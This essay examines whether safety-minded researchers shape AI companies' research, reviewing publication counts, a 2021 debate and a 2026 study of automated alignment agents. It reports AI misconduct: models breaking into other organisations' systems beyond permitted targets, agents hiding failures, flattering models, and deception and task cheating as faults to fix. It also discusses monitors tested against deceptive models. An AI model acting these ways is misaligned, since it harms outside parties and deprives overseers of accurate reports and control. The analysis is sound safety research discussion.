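*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition of safety and included Meta, Microsoft and six American universities. It found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. After credit for joint papers was divided, safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. By this measure, companies focus on safety at least as much as academics do.

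The topics differ, however. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and business risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers matched, compared with 6% of the universities'. On misinformation, the companies published 8 papers and the universities 53. The counts were much closer on accuracy, which covers faults like hallucinations and coding errors, with 24 from the companies and 28 from the universities. A critic of premise 3 would predict roughly this pattern, because customers complain about wrong answers, while misinformation mostly harms other people. A keyword search misses any paper that uses different words, though.

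Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial pressure and people worried about existential risk both led companies to study models in isolation and pay too little attention to the harm that products already do. If they are right, safety-focused staff have changed what companies study.

Strauss and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all had safety among their founding aims, each have far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. They don't report the same for Meta or Microsoft, although Microsoft published about six times as many generative AI papers as Anthropic. This fits the idea that safety-focused staff make a difference. But the study didn't collect papers from Meta's own website, and citations measure how much attention research gets, which depends partly on how famous the company's models are.

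For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke used a language model to estimate, from titles, whether each of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers published up to 2025 was about safety. The estimated share of safety publications rose over time at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic.

Readers pointed out that the count left out a separate site where Anthropic puts many safety posts. DeepMind's total includes a lot of scientific research unrelated to language models. Finke himself doubted that the measure was closely related to what he wanted to know. Taken at face value, the trends suggest that a developer founded by people worried about AI can shift towards product research, and that commercial growth doesn't stop another developer from doing more on safety.

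Both counts omit the developers that would make the best comparison. Finke reports that people he knows rank companies such as xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek well below Anthropic on safety, but he left them out because they don't keep such convenient lists of their research.

### Why publications are a poor guide

Companies keep some of their safety research secret, either to protect a commercial advantage or because explaining a defence would help attackers get around it. A purely commercial team might therefore do a lot of work that is missing from counts of published research. Researchers who care about safety everywhere have more reason to publish, so these counts may exaggerate their share of the work.

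Hiring makes commercial and safety motives even harder to separate. Suppose a company spends $5 million a year on interpretability and earns nothing from it directly, but the programme attracts ten excellent engineers who would otherwise each have cost $1 million more to recruit. The company gains $5 million overall, so it could justify the programme without any interest in safety. But if the engineers came because they cared about safety, this commercial incentive would not exist without safety-focused people.

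Expected laws have a similar effect, since a developer may build safety evaluations for regulators who are responding to people worried about severe harm. Someone counting papers would credit the company in both cases.

If the safety-focused researchers had not done this work, some of their employers would have hired other people to do similar work a little later. Some of the researchers might instead have spent their careers making AI more capable, which would have delayed the tools and sped up the development of the systems that need them.

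To separate these influences, researchers could record when each developer began using a particular tool, such as a monitor for agents in training. The most informative cases would be developers that built the tool before an accident, a law or a published version gave them a reason to. If developers with few safety-focused staff built it that early about as often as the others, premise 5 would look much stronger.

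### When companies are already trying

In 2021, two AI safety researchers debated whether extra people matter if rich companies are already working on the problem. One argued that trillion-dollar technology companies will keep trying to make their systems do what they want. He thought a talented newcomer should therefore study how companies and their AI systems will bargain, cooperate and govern one another, because these interactions will influence what companies want their AI to do.

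The other researcher agreed that companies would eventually work hard on alignment, but gave several reasons to start early:

- Companies were doing little at the time, so a few people could add a lot in proportion.
- A field is hard to expand quickly, so people who train early can make later investment more productive.
- AI might progress too fast for anyone to solve the problems at the last moment.
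- Customers and boards might be satisfied with a misaligned system that appeared to do a good job and passed the best audits people could understand.

His opponent replied that he wouldn't ask existing alignment researchers to stop, since technology companies still needed them. They disagreed mainly about where the next recruit should go.

The argument that each additional researcher greatly enlarges the field is weaker now that developers employ large teams on monitoring and security. One more person enlarges a field of ten by 10%, but a field of a thousand by only 0.1%. The argument that a product can satisfy customers and still have serious flaws has held up better. Testers liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, and customers can still buy an agent that hides its failures.

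The argument about early training depends on the difference between starting a field and scaling it. Suppose a small group needs eight years to develop a new method, and well-funded companies can work twice as fast. The group starts in 2020, and companies join in 2026 after an expensive accident. The group would need two more years, but the companies finish in one, so the method is ready in 2027. If nobody had started early, the companies would have needed four years and finished in 2030.

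In this example, premise 5 is true because companies would have built the tool anyway, but the early researchers still made it available three years sooner. That matters a great deal if somebody deploys a dangerous system in 2028, but very little if nobody does until 2035. A company could in principle also have started in 2020 and finished in 2024, but it would have paid for four years of research before the accident that made the method valuable to it.

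Mechanistic interpretability may no longer depend on the safety researchers who made it popular. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that safety researchers question its value and might turn away from it. The two expect that some funding would then disappear but other scientists would continue the work out of curiosity. Companies also now have interpretability products to sell. Control research is younger, and the part that tests monitors against a deliberately deceptive model has fewer paying customers to sustain it.

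### Automated researchers

AI systems may soon do much of this work, which would make the motives of human researchers less important. In August 2026 Anthropic released a study of this idea, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The study used teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and cheating on a task's stated goal.

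Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public tests of the fault. The agents could see one another's results before trying again, but they could not copy answers from a stronger model. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were rejected.

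The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

A model that went from 60% to 90% on a test closed 75% of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined these shares across tests using a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and then takes a root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third therefore scored zero, which discouraged agents from improving on one test and ignoring the others.

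The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison favours the agents in several ways. The people had one attempt and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%, but the 20% is the average of six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and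 people refine what the agents find.

This still supports premise 5. Each agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so a team of five working for the full 48 hours costs about $960, plus the cost of the processors. A company with no particular interest in safety could afford that to fix a fault its customers had noticed. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap on the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the result doesn't show how well the approach would work on other faults.

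The agents also relied on earlier human work. Almost all their methods for reducing flattery used one published technique. In a single trial, removing the survey of earlier research cut the share of the gap they closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. Chen and colleagues mention public tests including MASK, for deception, and HarmBench, for requests that try to trick a model into helping with something harmful. Researchers at Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety helped create both. Giving an agent a safety researcher's idea to start from didn't improve its results, but safety researchers had already helped define what counted as success.

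Someone therefore still has to choose the problems. Chen and colleagues picked widely studied faults, and they acknowledge that agents have no target when a fault is too new or too rare to have a test. They suggest training a model to predict which faults the next generation of AI will have. They also worry that faults that appear only after days of work will take much longer to fix, so safety could improve more slowly than capability.

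Anthropic's security incidents show how a company can be too late in choosing what to test for. After its models had broken into other organisations' systems, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without going beyond its permitted targets. Automated researchers can now work on the fault, but they could have started before the break-ins only if someone had thought to test for it.

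Automation may also make bad safety research harder to recognise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many tasks in alignment research have no clear test of success, and that agents could make systematic mistakes on them which neither people nor other agents notice. This could happen even if the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone. A company might then pay for a lot of safety research, sincerely believe that its next model was safe, and release it with a fault the research had missed.
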